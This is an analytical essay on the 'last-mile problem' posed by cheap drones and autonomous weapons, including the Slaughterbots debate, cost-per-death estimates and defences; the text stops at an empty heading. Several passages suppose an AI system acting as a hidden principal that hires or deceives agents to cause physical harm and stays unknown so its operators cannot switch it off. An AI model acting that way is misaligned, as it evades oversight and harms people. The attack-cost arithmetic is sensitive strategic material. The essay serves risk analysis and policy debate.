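# The last-mile problem: cheap, expendable machines that do physical harm for an AI system or a person

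## What the last-mile problem is

The last-mile problem is how to inflict physical harm on a distant target. A person, group, state or AI system may know exactly whom it wants to hurt or what it wants to wreck, and still be hundreds of miles away. Attackers without missiles or an air force have usually sent a person, who may refuse, fail, get caught or reveal who sent them. Some AI researchers and security analysts argue that drones and autonomous weapons can now do the job instead. They say these machines can find a target, are cheap enough to lose, and may leave no trace of who sent them.

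The principal is the person, group, state or AI system on whose behalf someone or something does the harm. The last-mile agent is the machine or person that carries out the physical act for the principal.

Suppose a man in Lisbon wants to break a particular window in Oslo. He could fly there and throw a stone, but the police might arrest him on the spot. He could pay somebody in Oslo, but he would have to find a willing person, who would then know something about him. Or he could send a machine. If it crashed into a tree, he would lose only its price and could send another. This works well for him only because he is hard to reach. If the police could trace the wreck to him, they could still arrest him, however little the machine cost. A principal that nobody can find or punish loses only the agent when the agent fails, so it has the most to gain from expendable agents.

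Terrorist groups have faced this problem for a long time. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, notes that advanced militaries have long sought weapons that strike accurately from a distance, and that terrorists, who lacked them, relied on ambush and on cultures that encourage self-sacrifice. A suicide bomber can reach the target, but the group must recruit and persuade each one and can use each only once.

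The phrase "last mile" began in the telecommunications industry, which had trouble connecting individual homes to the main network. The logistics industry later adopted it for the final leg of a delivery, from the depot to the customer's door, which is the sense that fits here. People who make the argument about drones mostly don't use the phrase. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, uses "last-mile module" in a much narrower sense, for a chip that lets a drone home in on its target by sight after it loses contact with its pilot.

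### Who the principal might be

In most of the literature, the principals are criminal or terrorist groups. Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* traces how Hezbollah and Hamas, with state support, pioneered the use of drones for reconnaissance, propaganda and attacks, and how the Islamic State and al-Qaida began using commercial models in the mid-2010s. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* describes two attacks from 2018. In January, an unidentified Syrian rebel group sent 13 homemade drones against two Russian bases, and in August somebody tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with exploding drones. Drones have kept getting cheaper since then. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that nearly anyone with a credit card and a data signal can get one, and that drone plots by domestic extremists have risen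 rapidly.

States are also principals, and they usually act openly. In February 2026 the US military used a low-cost one-way attack drone called LUCAS in its war on Iran, according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A state that wants to hide its involvement could give such weapons to a proxy.

The AI system differs from the others on the list because it may have no body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, separate virtual AI, which exists only as software, from embodied AI, which can act in the physical world and so can cause physical harm directly. A virtual system would need a last-mile agent for any physical act, whether a robot, a drone or a person it had hired or deceived. In the last-mile argument the AI system is the principal and gives the orders, although people normally think of the human as the principal and the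 AI as the agent. Even that usual arrangement is legally unsettled. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* lists the application of principal-agent frameworks to AI agents among the likely points of contention.

### Three levels of autonomy

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, whether or not a person steers it. This definition excludes uncrewed boats and ground vehicles. Drones vary widely in how much they do for themselves, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating three levels of autonomy as one.

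At the lowest level of autonomy, a person steers the drone all the way. The standard example is the small "first-person-view" drone used in the war in Ukraine. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed and flies it into the target.

The next level adds terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. A pilot flies the same small drone to the area and picks out a vehicle, and the software steers it the rest of the way. Choussat describes this arrangement, in which people do most of the flying, as common at the front.

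The highest level is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. It doesn't have to fly or be new. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander sets to fire at any moving object within an area. The entry also counts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence among systems that choose and engage targets on their own, because a human supervisor can hardly keep pace with them. It uses the common labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for the human's position, and concedes that the last two differ in degree.

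Diplomats have spent years working out where the top level begins. A UN expert group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if its user employs it only to damage objects. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the definition.

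Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair explained how to read the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. He also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular military formation, from a class of targets within which the system selects what to strike. That is roughly the line between terminal guidance, where a person points the drone at one truck, and an autonomous weapon, which is told to attack trucks and selects which ones.

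The same distinction applies to LUCAS, a drone that RSIS cites to show that the challenges of autonomous weapons are no longer theoretical. LUCAS navigates to its target by itself, but a drone can do that without being able to choose the target.

It is often hard to tell from outside which level an attack involved. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how large a part people played in a given strike. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones but not widely deployed. Most of the evidence about cheap drones in war therefore concerns the two lower levels, and readers should be careful about treating it as a record of autonomous weapons.

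### The open letter and the film

Much of the argument in its present form goes back to the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), a short public letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. AI and robotics researchers announced it on 28 July that year, at the opening of a large AI conference. The letter's example of an autonomous weapon was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. It expressly excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions.

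The letter argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, the others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no costly or rare raw materials, so mass production would make them cheap and common, the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would eventually reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter listed assassination and the selective killing of an ethnic group among the tasks they would suit, and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots reported that 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed by January 2016. The institute's page now shows 34,378 signatures.

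Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came to think that letters of this kind were not getting their message across. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said a senior US defence official had assured him that there was no risk of a Skynet, the machine that takes over the world in the *Terminator* films. Russell and others who shared his concerns had not been worried about Skynet. So he wrote a one-page outline for a film, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

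The result was *Slaughterbots*, a film just under eight minutes long. In it, the head of a fictional company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, dodges, and carries a small explosive charge, which it uses on a mannequin. He is selling the drones in bulk, and The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* quotes his promise that the buyer can remove an enemy "virtually risk-free". An unknown party then obtains the drones and uses them to kill senators and later student activists, and the authorities have no clear leads. Russell appears at the end to warn that the component technologies already exist. All the drones on screen are computer-generated.

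Russell presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during a UN meeting on autonomous weapons (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). The film spread quickly online, and a rebuttal appeared within weeks.

### The four premises

Stripped of its actors, the film's plot needs four things to be true, and so does the last-mile argument in general:

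1. The machines work well enough.
2. They are cheap enough to lose.
3. The principal stays unknown.
4. Defences cannot keep up.

What counts as "well enough" depends on who uses the weapon. Fishman lists three practical problems with weapons that pick their own targets: they are imprecise, an expensive one that fails is a waste, and hitting the wrong people has political and moral consequences. He thinks all three will restrain states more than terrorists, who attack soft targets and so have often accepted crude weapons. Software that tells vehicles apart by size would be inadequate for most armies but might be good enough for a group that cares little about whom it hits. Fishman also grants that autonomous force is "still a work in progress" in Ukraine and the Levant, so for him the premise is partly a forecast.

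Cheapness is also relative. A machine is cheap enough to lose if the principal can pay for all the failures that come with each success, so the failure rate matters as well as the price of a single drone (Choussat gives $500 for the front-line kind).

Whether the principal stays unknown depends on attribution, which means establishing who made a weapon, who launched it and who ordered its use. These can be three different parties, and identifying one may do little to identify the others. For example, a factory's name on a mass-market drone does not identify the buyer. Some principals don't need to stay unknown, such as a state fighting an open war or a terrorist group that claims an attack because it wants the credit. Staying unknown matters most to a principal that could not survive being found out, which might be a criminal, a government acting through proxies, or an AI system that its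 operators could switch off.

The claim about defences covers both counter-drone systems, which detect, identify, disable or destroy drones, and hardening, which makes the target more difficult to damage, with nets, shelters or spare equipment, for instance. The usual worry is a distributed attack, in which many separate machines attack one place or many places at once. These machines need not be a swarm, which is a set of drones that coordinate with one another. The 13 drones over the Russian bases in 2018 made up a distributed attack, but they were a swarm only if they coordinated in flight. The defender's measure of success is leak-through, the share of attacking machines that get past the defences. For example, a leak-through of 5 percent means that 10 out of 200 machines get past.

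### Why fragile machines can still be enough

A single small drone often fails. Small drones break easily and get lost, jamming throws them off, and defenders stop them. Choussat, who thinks the danger is grave, says that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets, but that they have been strategically decisive anyway.

The arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose each machine succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* machines succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in four for the window in Oslo, a single machine will probably miss, but four have a 68 percent chance of breaking the window and ten have a 94 percent chance. On average the man in Lisbon uses four machines per success, so he has to decide whether the window is worth four machines to him. Russell made the same point to Crowder when he said that such a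 weapon need only be 90 percent reliable, "or even 50 percent", whereas a self-driving car has to meet a far higher standard.

A human agent does not fit this calculation nearly as well. Ten hired men of whom nine fail are nine possible witnesses.

However, fragile machines fail more often, so an attacker needs more of them, and with them either more pilots or more autonomy. Russell thought that somebody with a few dozen drones might as well have people fly them, since human pilots were more effective for the time being, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at the scale of tens of thousands. An attack on one person or one building could therefore use remotely steered drones of a kind that already exists. Killing on the scale of a city would require autonomous weapons, which nobody has yet shown working in such numbers.

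The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and often they will not be. If one jammer covers the whole approach, or every machine has the same software fault, the tenth drone fails for the same reason as the first, and sending more adds little. A failed first attempt may also warn the victim, who can then leave or take cover.

A principal that sends ten drones to get one through may leave nine wrecks for investigators to examine, as well as any trail from buying ten drones. Sending more machines makes up for their fragility but makes it harder for the principal to stay unknown, so a principal that relies on both numbers and anonymity has to balance the two.

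## The case that cheap autonomous weapons let a few people kill many and stay unknown

The most worried advocates of the last-mile argument are concerned mainly with how many drones one person could use at once. With ordinary weapons, the number of deaths rises with the number of people who fight. Somebody has to aim each rifle, so a commander who wants a thousand rifles firing must find, pay and persuade a thousand people. The same limit applies to drones as long as people choose the targets, even with terminal guidance.

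One person can activate ten autonomous weapons or ten thousand, so the limit becomes the number of machines. Stuart Russell calls this property scalability, a term from computer science. In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), a podcast transcript, he gives the example of Google, which answers billions of queries by adding computers instead of people. If killing scales in the same way, he says, the result is a weapon of mass destruction.

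Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, builds the same idea into his definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which is one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths with very little support and, in particular, without an army. Nuclear weapons meet this definition, and he thinks small autonomous weapons that hunt people would too. He is much less concerned about machines that attack crewed military vehicles, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate. In Breaking Defense's 2019 article *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, Russell said that he was also not too worried about swarms of robotic tanks, since a new tank costs around $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city.

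Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare and unconventional weapons who joined Russell on the podcast, argues that anyone who wants to use thousands of drones has to let them act for themselves. One security guard can watch 50 video feeds as long as they show empty corridors, but nobody could supervise nearly as many drones in a battle, where everything moves and the enemy is trying to hide.

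Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but people still have to make, store, move and maintain the machines. The minimum number of people this takes depends on whether they build the weapons or buy them.

### Four obstacles to killing

Aguirre lists four things that usually hold back a person who wants to kill another: technical difficulty, fear of being caught, physical risk during the act, and an innate moral aversion to killing. He thinks a programmable autonomous weapon reduces or eliminates all four.

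Killing becomes easier because the skill is in the software, which anyone who has it can copy. Choussat, like Fishman, thinks crude machines will be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits. On a battlefield, a machine has to tell friends from enemies, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Choussat says people still do most of this better, so he expects drones to be good enough for mass terrorism well before they can replace human pilots in war.

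Aguirre expects attackers to be less afraid of being caught because the weapon is harder to trace. They also face less physical danger, since they can be miles away. The reduced danger could draw in people who would kill only if they expected to survive, though it makes no difference to a suicide bomber.

Autonomous weapons weaken the moral obstacle to killing partly because the attacker need not see the victim. Aguirre also thinks that precision could make mass killing easier to justify. Someone who would recoil from bombing a city might accept a weapon that kills only members of one ethnic group, or only people on a list, if he has persuaded himself that they deserve it.

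Cheap autonomous weapons will lead to more killing only if the obstacles they remove are what prevents it now, and Aguirre makes his claim about a dramatic increase conditional on this. Kallenborn pointed out on the podcast that terrorists can already kill with a knife or a car, and that terrorist organisations have ordinary problems with money and loyalty. If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, cheaper weapons will not change much. The argument is stronger for the assassination of well-guarded people. Bodyguards can stop a man with a knife, but Kallenborn notes that they have failed completely if they shoot down 19 of 20 drones and the last one kills the head of state.

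### What each death would cost

Aguirre supports his case with a rough estimate of cost. It uses three numbers:

cost per death = price of one machine × delivery factor ÷ success rate

He thinks mass production could plausibly bring the price of a machine down to $100. He doubles that to cover delivery to the target and assumes half of the machines kill someone. That gives $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or $400 per death, and $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

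He compares this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions to develop and tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per warhead. He cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton strike on downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. If the warhead cost $100 million, that would be $500 per death, close to his figure for drones but only after an enormous investment. He also expects autonomous weapons to become cheaper and more effective, while nuclear weapons have mostly stopped doing so.

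The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. The table keeps Aguirre's delivery factor of 2 and changes the other two numbers.

| Price of one machine | Success rate | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million | 200,000 |
| $500 | 50% | $2,000 | $200 million | 200,000 |
| $100 | 5% | $4,000 | $400 million | 2 million |
| $500 | 5% | $20,000 | $2 billion | 2 million |

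If the price is five times higher and the success rate ten times lower, each death costs fifty times as much. Kallenborn recalls estimates that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had resources of around a billion dollars. A group that rich could pay $40 million for such an attack but not $2 billion. Many governments could pay either, so a medium-sized state could buy the weapon even on the pessimistic figures. At $20,000 per death, however, it would no longer be cheap compared with a nuclear warhead, except for a state that would first have to develop one.

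The last column may matter more than the cost, because it is harder to manufacture, store and move ten times as many machines without anybody noticing.

All three of Aguirre's inputs are guesses. The $100 is a forecast price for a product nobody was selling, and the delivery factor is a round number. The $500 in the table is Choussat's price for the small drones in use at the front, which people mostly steer. He expects a machine that can enter a building and find people by itself to cost thousands of dollars within a few years, if it doesn't already. At $2,000 and a 5 percent success rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $8 billion. Neither success rate comes from a trial, and the results of small drones against soldiers in Ukraine are an uncertain guide to what autonomous ones would do to civilians.

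The formula also applies the same success rate to every machine, from the first to the last. People would go indoors and the authorities would respond, so the rate would probably fall as the attack went on. But at the start, civilians with no warning might be easier targets than soldiers.

The estimate shows that no obvious physical or economic law keeps killing on this scale expensive, but it can't rule out a price fifty or two hundred times the $40 million figure.

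### Tens of weapons and a hundred thousand

Russell separates two kinds of attack that people often confuse. The first uses a few dozen home-made weapons. He told the podcast that he expects this to happen and doesn't think anyone can prevent it. He estimates that a typical truck bomb in a crowded market kills 50 to 100 people, and thinks such attacks could become about ten times as deadly. That multiple is a guess too. Human pilots could fly that many drones, so much of this danger would exist without autonomous weapons.

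The second kind of attack uses roughly 100,000 weapons and could wipe out a city or an ethnic group. Russell thinks this could happen only if governments allow large-scale manufacturing. An attacker couldn't build that many in a garage and would have to buy them. He had already told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was within reach and that the barrier was mass production.

The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, challenged Russell on this, saying it seemed easier for somebody with a degree in computer science and mechanical engineering to build an autonomous weapon in a garage than a chemical one. Russell disagreed, and said that in any case the issue was making 100,000 of them. The chemistry of some chemical weapons is simple enough for a school classroom, yet few groups have used them on a large scale. Russell credits this to a treaty, national laws, stigma and the monitoring of ingredients.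 He thinks controls on the industry could limit drone attacks in the same way, although he doubts anyone can stop the software from spreading.

Without such controls, he expects autonomous weapons to spread as assault rifles did. He says there are 75 million Kalashnikovs in private hands and calls it naive to think that millions of swarming weapons would stay with disciplined Western armies.

Kallenborn agreed only in part. Small quadcopters might spread like rifles, he said, but swarms that combine large vehicles and advanced weapons would be harder to get. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose money and determination were not enough to make biological weapons. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, and came out unharmed. Russell replied that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already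 sell autonomous ones, so a similar group today would not have to make its own.

Russell's reply is persuasive if the market develops as he fears. In 2021 he knew of demonstrations with up to about 250 drones doing fairly simple things, but of none with 10,000 that could fight as a unit. He thought a crash programme with enough money and talent could produce mass swarm weapons in under two years. Five years later, Choussat describes indiscriminate weapons of this kind as "not far off" and is unsure whether they already exist.

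For attacks that kill more than a thousand people, Aguirre thinks smaller states that make or buy the weapons are a far greater danger than a terrorist group working alone. Terrorists might then get the weapons from a state by gift, sale or theft. This concession narrows the claim further, because the "few people" behind a mass-casualty attack would most likely run a government or have a supplier with a factory.

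### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn (2020) tested Russell's label in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies. He thinks the label has practical effects. Treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and outer space without defining them, and such weapons can change what voters will support. In a 2012 poll, 17 percent of Americans supported US military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people.

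The US government alone has used at least twenty definitions of "weapon of mass destruction". Kallenborn looked for the reasons people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as special, rather than choosing one of these definitions. He found three reasons: these weapons can do enormous harm, they can't spare civilians, and they work through unusual means, such as disease or radiation.

Kallenborn thinks swarms can do enough harm to qualify, because an attacker can add drones until the swarm passes any threshold for mass casualties. To show how quickly numbers can grow, he cites Intel in a shorter article for the Modern War Institute. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because holding a formation is a very different task from finding people and attacking them. Kallenborn also notes in his own study that the drones in the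 light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm, since they followed programmed paths and did not communicate.

Kallenborn's answer on sparing civilians depends on who chooses the targets. If a person does, that person can hold fire, and the swarm is morally like any other long-range weapon. He therefore applies the label only to what he calls armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, which move and choose targets by themselves. To fight lawfully, such a swarm would have to tell a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow. It would also have to recognise that a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and that a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a legitimate target. He did not expect machines to manage this in the near future. A drone that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may also pass the error on to thousands of others in the swarm.

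The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines may eventually do this better than soldiers, partly because a machine doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. If he is right, Kallenborn's second reason would weaken but not disappear, because, as Russell points out, people who can build careful weapons can also build careless ones.

Kallenborn's worry that machines can't tell lawful targets from other people is compatible with Aguirre's fear of machines that pick out one ethnic group. Deciding whether somebody is a lawful target takes judgement about the situation, while a crude guess at ethnicity may need only a person's appearance. Kallenborn himself warns that particularly ruthless states may want swarms for genocide.

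Swarms fail Russell's third test because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. Russell regards the first two tests as sufficient, but the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus, responding to him in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, doubts that small anti-personnel autonomous weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction.

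Kallenborn said on the podcast that a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that he couldn't imagine them matching the largest hydrogen bombs. Russell answered that the aim of war is to make others do what you want. He said a swarm might control a city the size of New York by killing a small, selected part of its population, leaving the buildings and factories intact for the victor.

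### Deterrence and secrecy

Kallenborn thinks drone swarms could kill very large numbers of unprotected people but would make a poor strategic deterrent (a weapon whose owner keeps an enemy from acting by threatening to use it). The threat works only if the enemy believes the weapon will get through. Many traditional weapons can shoot down drones, and interfering with the drones' communications or software might disable a whole swarm. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He concludes that nuclear weapons will remain far more reliable.

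Choussat thinks swarms would be a good deterrent. In his view, chemical weapons cause much fear but little destruction, so using them mainly invites retaliation. Biological weapons act slowly and may spread to the country that released them. A swarm could besiege a city and stay within it, so a government could threaten to use one with more confidence.

Kallenborn and Choussat disagree less than it seems. Kallenborn mainly compares swarms with nuclear weapons, while Choussat mainly compares them with the alternatives open to a state that has no nuclear weapons. A swarm could be a worse deterrent than a nuclear missile but a better one than nerve gas. Choussat expects swarms to be only marginally useful to the existing great powers and most attractive to rogue states. The two mainly disagree about how many drones would get past the defences, and neither can point to a case in which somebody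 tried to deter an enemy with a swarm.

A deterrent also works only if others know who owns it, so a state that buys swarms for this purpose gives up the anonymity in the last-mile argument. The principals who want anonymity are those who intend to attack, and Kallenborn also doubts that swarms suit them. Drones make an attacker harder to trace, he says, because whoever controls them can be far away. But a large swarm is loud and easy to see, so an assassin's target may have time to take cover, and fallen drones will give investigators clues. He thinks a single drone suits a secret attack much better, and that swarms will appeal mainly to attackers who don't mind being known or who want the publicity.

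Russell is less hopeful that investigators could trace an attack. He told the podcast that this is "a really hard problem", and that it is for existing weapons too.

These positions are compatible if we account for the size of the attack. A principal who sends one drone or a few has the best chance of staying unknown, but will not kill a whole city. One who sends 100,000 needs a supplier, and the list of suspects is short as long as only a handful of factories can make such weapons. If the weapons became as common as Kalashnikovs, investigators could learn much less about the buyer from a wreck. Killing many people anonymously therefore depends on the open market that Russell wants to prevent.

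### Whether such weapons could threaten humanity as a whole

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin asks what it would take for drones to kill everyone, or nearly everyone. He starts with a simple model in which there are no defences, every drone works, and each kills one person. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion. At $30 each, his 2018 price for a small camera drone, the drones alone would cost $300 billion, which he considers out of reach for both terrorists and superpowers.

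He then assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon. That allows $10 per person, so each drone must cost less than $10. The actual limit would be much lower, because the model assumes perfect machines and free delivery. With Aguirre's delivery factor of 2 and success rate of 50 percent, the price would have to fall to $2.50, or to 25 cents if the success rate were 5 percent. Turchin says that the price may need to be below $1. He estimates that producing a thousand times as many drones would cut the cost of each one to a seventh, which would bring a $10 drone to somewhat over $1.

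He sets other conditions besides price. The drones would need a range of more than a thousand kilometres, perhaps with larger drones to carry them, and would have to get past defences that had not kept up with them. Governments would have to build tens of billions of them as a strategic weapon, most plausibly during an arms race or a world war. A command error, a cyberattack or a deliberate order would then have to turn them on everyone. All this would have to happen before anyone built superintelligent AI, because he assumes such a system would make drone swarms a secondary concern.

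Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1 percent. He doesn't calculate this figure or attach a date to it, so it is a judgement that the event is possible but unlikely. His conditions for such an extinction are more informative, because most of them would be visible years in advance. Tens of billions of drones, for example, would take a long time to build.

He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. In a world war, nuclear weapons might destroy cities and bunkers while biological weapons reached remote populations, and drones could hunt people who survived both. He also expects anonymous attacks, and attacks staged to look like someone else's work, to raise the risk of such a war.

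Similarly, Aguirre worries most that a small clash could grow into a war nobody chose, possibly a nuclear one, if autonomous weapons on both sides react to one another faster than people can intervene. He calculates that if autonomous weapons made nuclear war even a tenth more likely, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 and 150 million. The range is wide because estimates of the present risk differ so much. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risks, also look beyond swarms, and outline six ways in which using AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could increase the danger.

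## The case that the danger is overstated

The best-known rebuttal of *Slaughterbots* came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. By December 2017 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. He disputed four assumptions about what governments and terrorists would do with it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article that takes his side, quotes in full:

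1. Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
2. There are no effective defences against them.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
4. Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. Russell and Aguirre replied in January 2018 with their colleagues Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their central argument, Russell's point that a small number of people can launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons. They thought this scalability followed inescapably from autonomy.

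### Mass production

Russell and his co-authors gave the Switchblade as an example of mass production. Factories were already making this fixed-wing drone, which has a wingspan of 0.6 metres and is meant for attacking people.

Later events have settled half of this dispute. Governments do mass-produce small lethal drones, and *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes non-state groups racing to do the same. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* gives prices as low as a few hundred dollars and attributes up to 90 percent of Russia's casualties in Ukraine to drones. Russia attacks apartment blocks and shopping malls with larger long-range drones, so concern for civilians does not hold every government back.

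The other half of the assumption is that governments will build micro-drones for mass destruction, and so far Scharre has the stronger case on that point. People still steer most of the small drones in Ukraine. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021, Russell gave the example of the Kargu, a football-sized drone whose Turkish maker advertised that it could recognise faces and attack autonomously. The advertisement shows that the company expected customers for such a weapon, but it is poor evidence of how well the weapon works. Even Choussat says that most countries have little reason to build indiscriminate drones, because an army needs weapons that can distinguish the enemy from its own troops. He fears that falling prices could change this, and that some states would then want such drones as a deterrent or to give to terrorist proxies.

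Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, is another sceptic. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have deployed weapons with substantial autonomy since the early 1980s. In Schneider's summary of the interview, the serious risks come less from killer drones than from generals who trust their software too much. That record is reassuring about ship-mounted guns and radar-seeking missiles, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that cost a few hundred dollars and hunt people.

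### Defences

Scharre disputed the film's claim that nobody can defend against the drones, arguing that every military technology has a countermeasure. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He recommended layers of defence against the film's bigger drones, which blast holes in walls to let the small ones in.

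The argument about unlimited numbers matters because some defences run out and others don't. An intact wire screen works as well against the hundredth drone as the first, but nobody can put one around every crowd. Interceptor missiles can protect a wide area, but only until the defender runs out. According to The Week, defenders in the 2026 war with Iran shot down most of the Iranian drones and badly depleted American interceptor stocks in doing so.

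Some defences therefore work, although Scharre's chicken wire does little to protect people in the open. David Hambling, whose work the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editors* introduces, finds no good single solution on the battlefield. He thinks defence is even harder outside a war, where people are less prepared and the rules may forbid them to engage a drone at all.

### Keeping the weapons from terrorists

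Scharre disputed the idea that governments would lose control of weapons made for their own armies. But he thought the technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon was "already too ubiquitous to stop", and compared it with the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. He also argued that a ban would do nothing about home-made weapons. Russell and his co-authors answered that the historical record contradicts the view that a ban would be ineffective.

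Russell and Scharre can both be right, since a treaty may restrict the weapons that factories sell without stopping people from building their own at home. Russell thinks nobody can prevent attacks with a few dozen home-made drones, so the two disagree mainly about factory-made weapons.

Events since 2018 have weakened Scharre's argument on this point. Hambling singles out three types of drone that matter for counter-terrorism: camera quadcopters, first-person-view racing drones, and long-range attack drones like Iran's Shahed. Shops sell the quadcopters and racing drones to the public, so an army can't keep them from terrorists by guarding its own stockpiles. A government may also want a group to have its weapons. Iran sponsors the Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen, who claimed responsibility for the 2019 drone attack on two Saudi oil sites. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) report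 in *Swarming Terror* that the attack stopped more than half of Saudi Arabia's daily oil output, and that later evidence pointed to Iran itself. The attack may instead be a case of a state hiding behind a group's name.

This makes it hard to believe that the film's palm-sized hunters would be an exception and stay out of terrorists' hands if armies bought them by the million. It doesn't prove that terrorists would get them, and no army is known to have them in bulk.

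### Large coordinated attacks

The record better supports Scharre on whether terrorists can coordinate a large attack. Kallenborn and colleagues quote a US general who described 12 "killer bees", armed commercial quadcopters that the Islamic State had in the air at one point during the 2016 battle for Mosul, when it was fighting to keep the city.

In the larger example, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in June 2025 with more than 100 first-person-view drones that it had smuggled across the border (CNAS, 2025). The operation showed that an attacker can get a large number of drones deep into hostile territory unnoticed, but this attacker was a government at war, and the operation still relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief.

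Russell and his co-authors would say that autonomy removes the need for all this organisation. That claim is untested because nobody has yet attacked with large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons.

### What Scharre has said since

Scharre now accepts much of the argument about numbers. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous drones. Pilots are scarce and take time to train, while software costs almost nothing to copy. He expects the change to help small actors relatively more, because it lowers the price of air power.

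Scharre (2026) went further in a June 2026 article on the war with Iran, reprinted in CNAS's *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). He concludes that cheap drones and AI let smaller states and nonstate actors "punch above their weight". Over 39 days, Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. The attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and killed seven US service members.

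These claims about military power don't commit him to the film's plot. On the podcast, he expects slow progress, with isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, small swarms doing limited jobs in 15 to 20, and battles too fast for people to manage in perhaps 30 or 40. He thinks the main cause of the delay is that armies are slow to imagine, buy and learn to use new weapons. The US Air Force, for example, struggled with drones partly because its officers thought of themselves as pilots.

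An armed group has no fighter pilots to object to the machines, so it would avoid some of that delay. It would still have to learn by trial and error what the machines are good for, in secret and with less money.

### Simpler ways to kill at random

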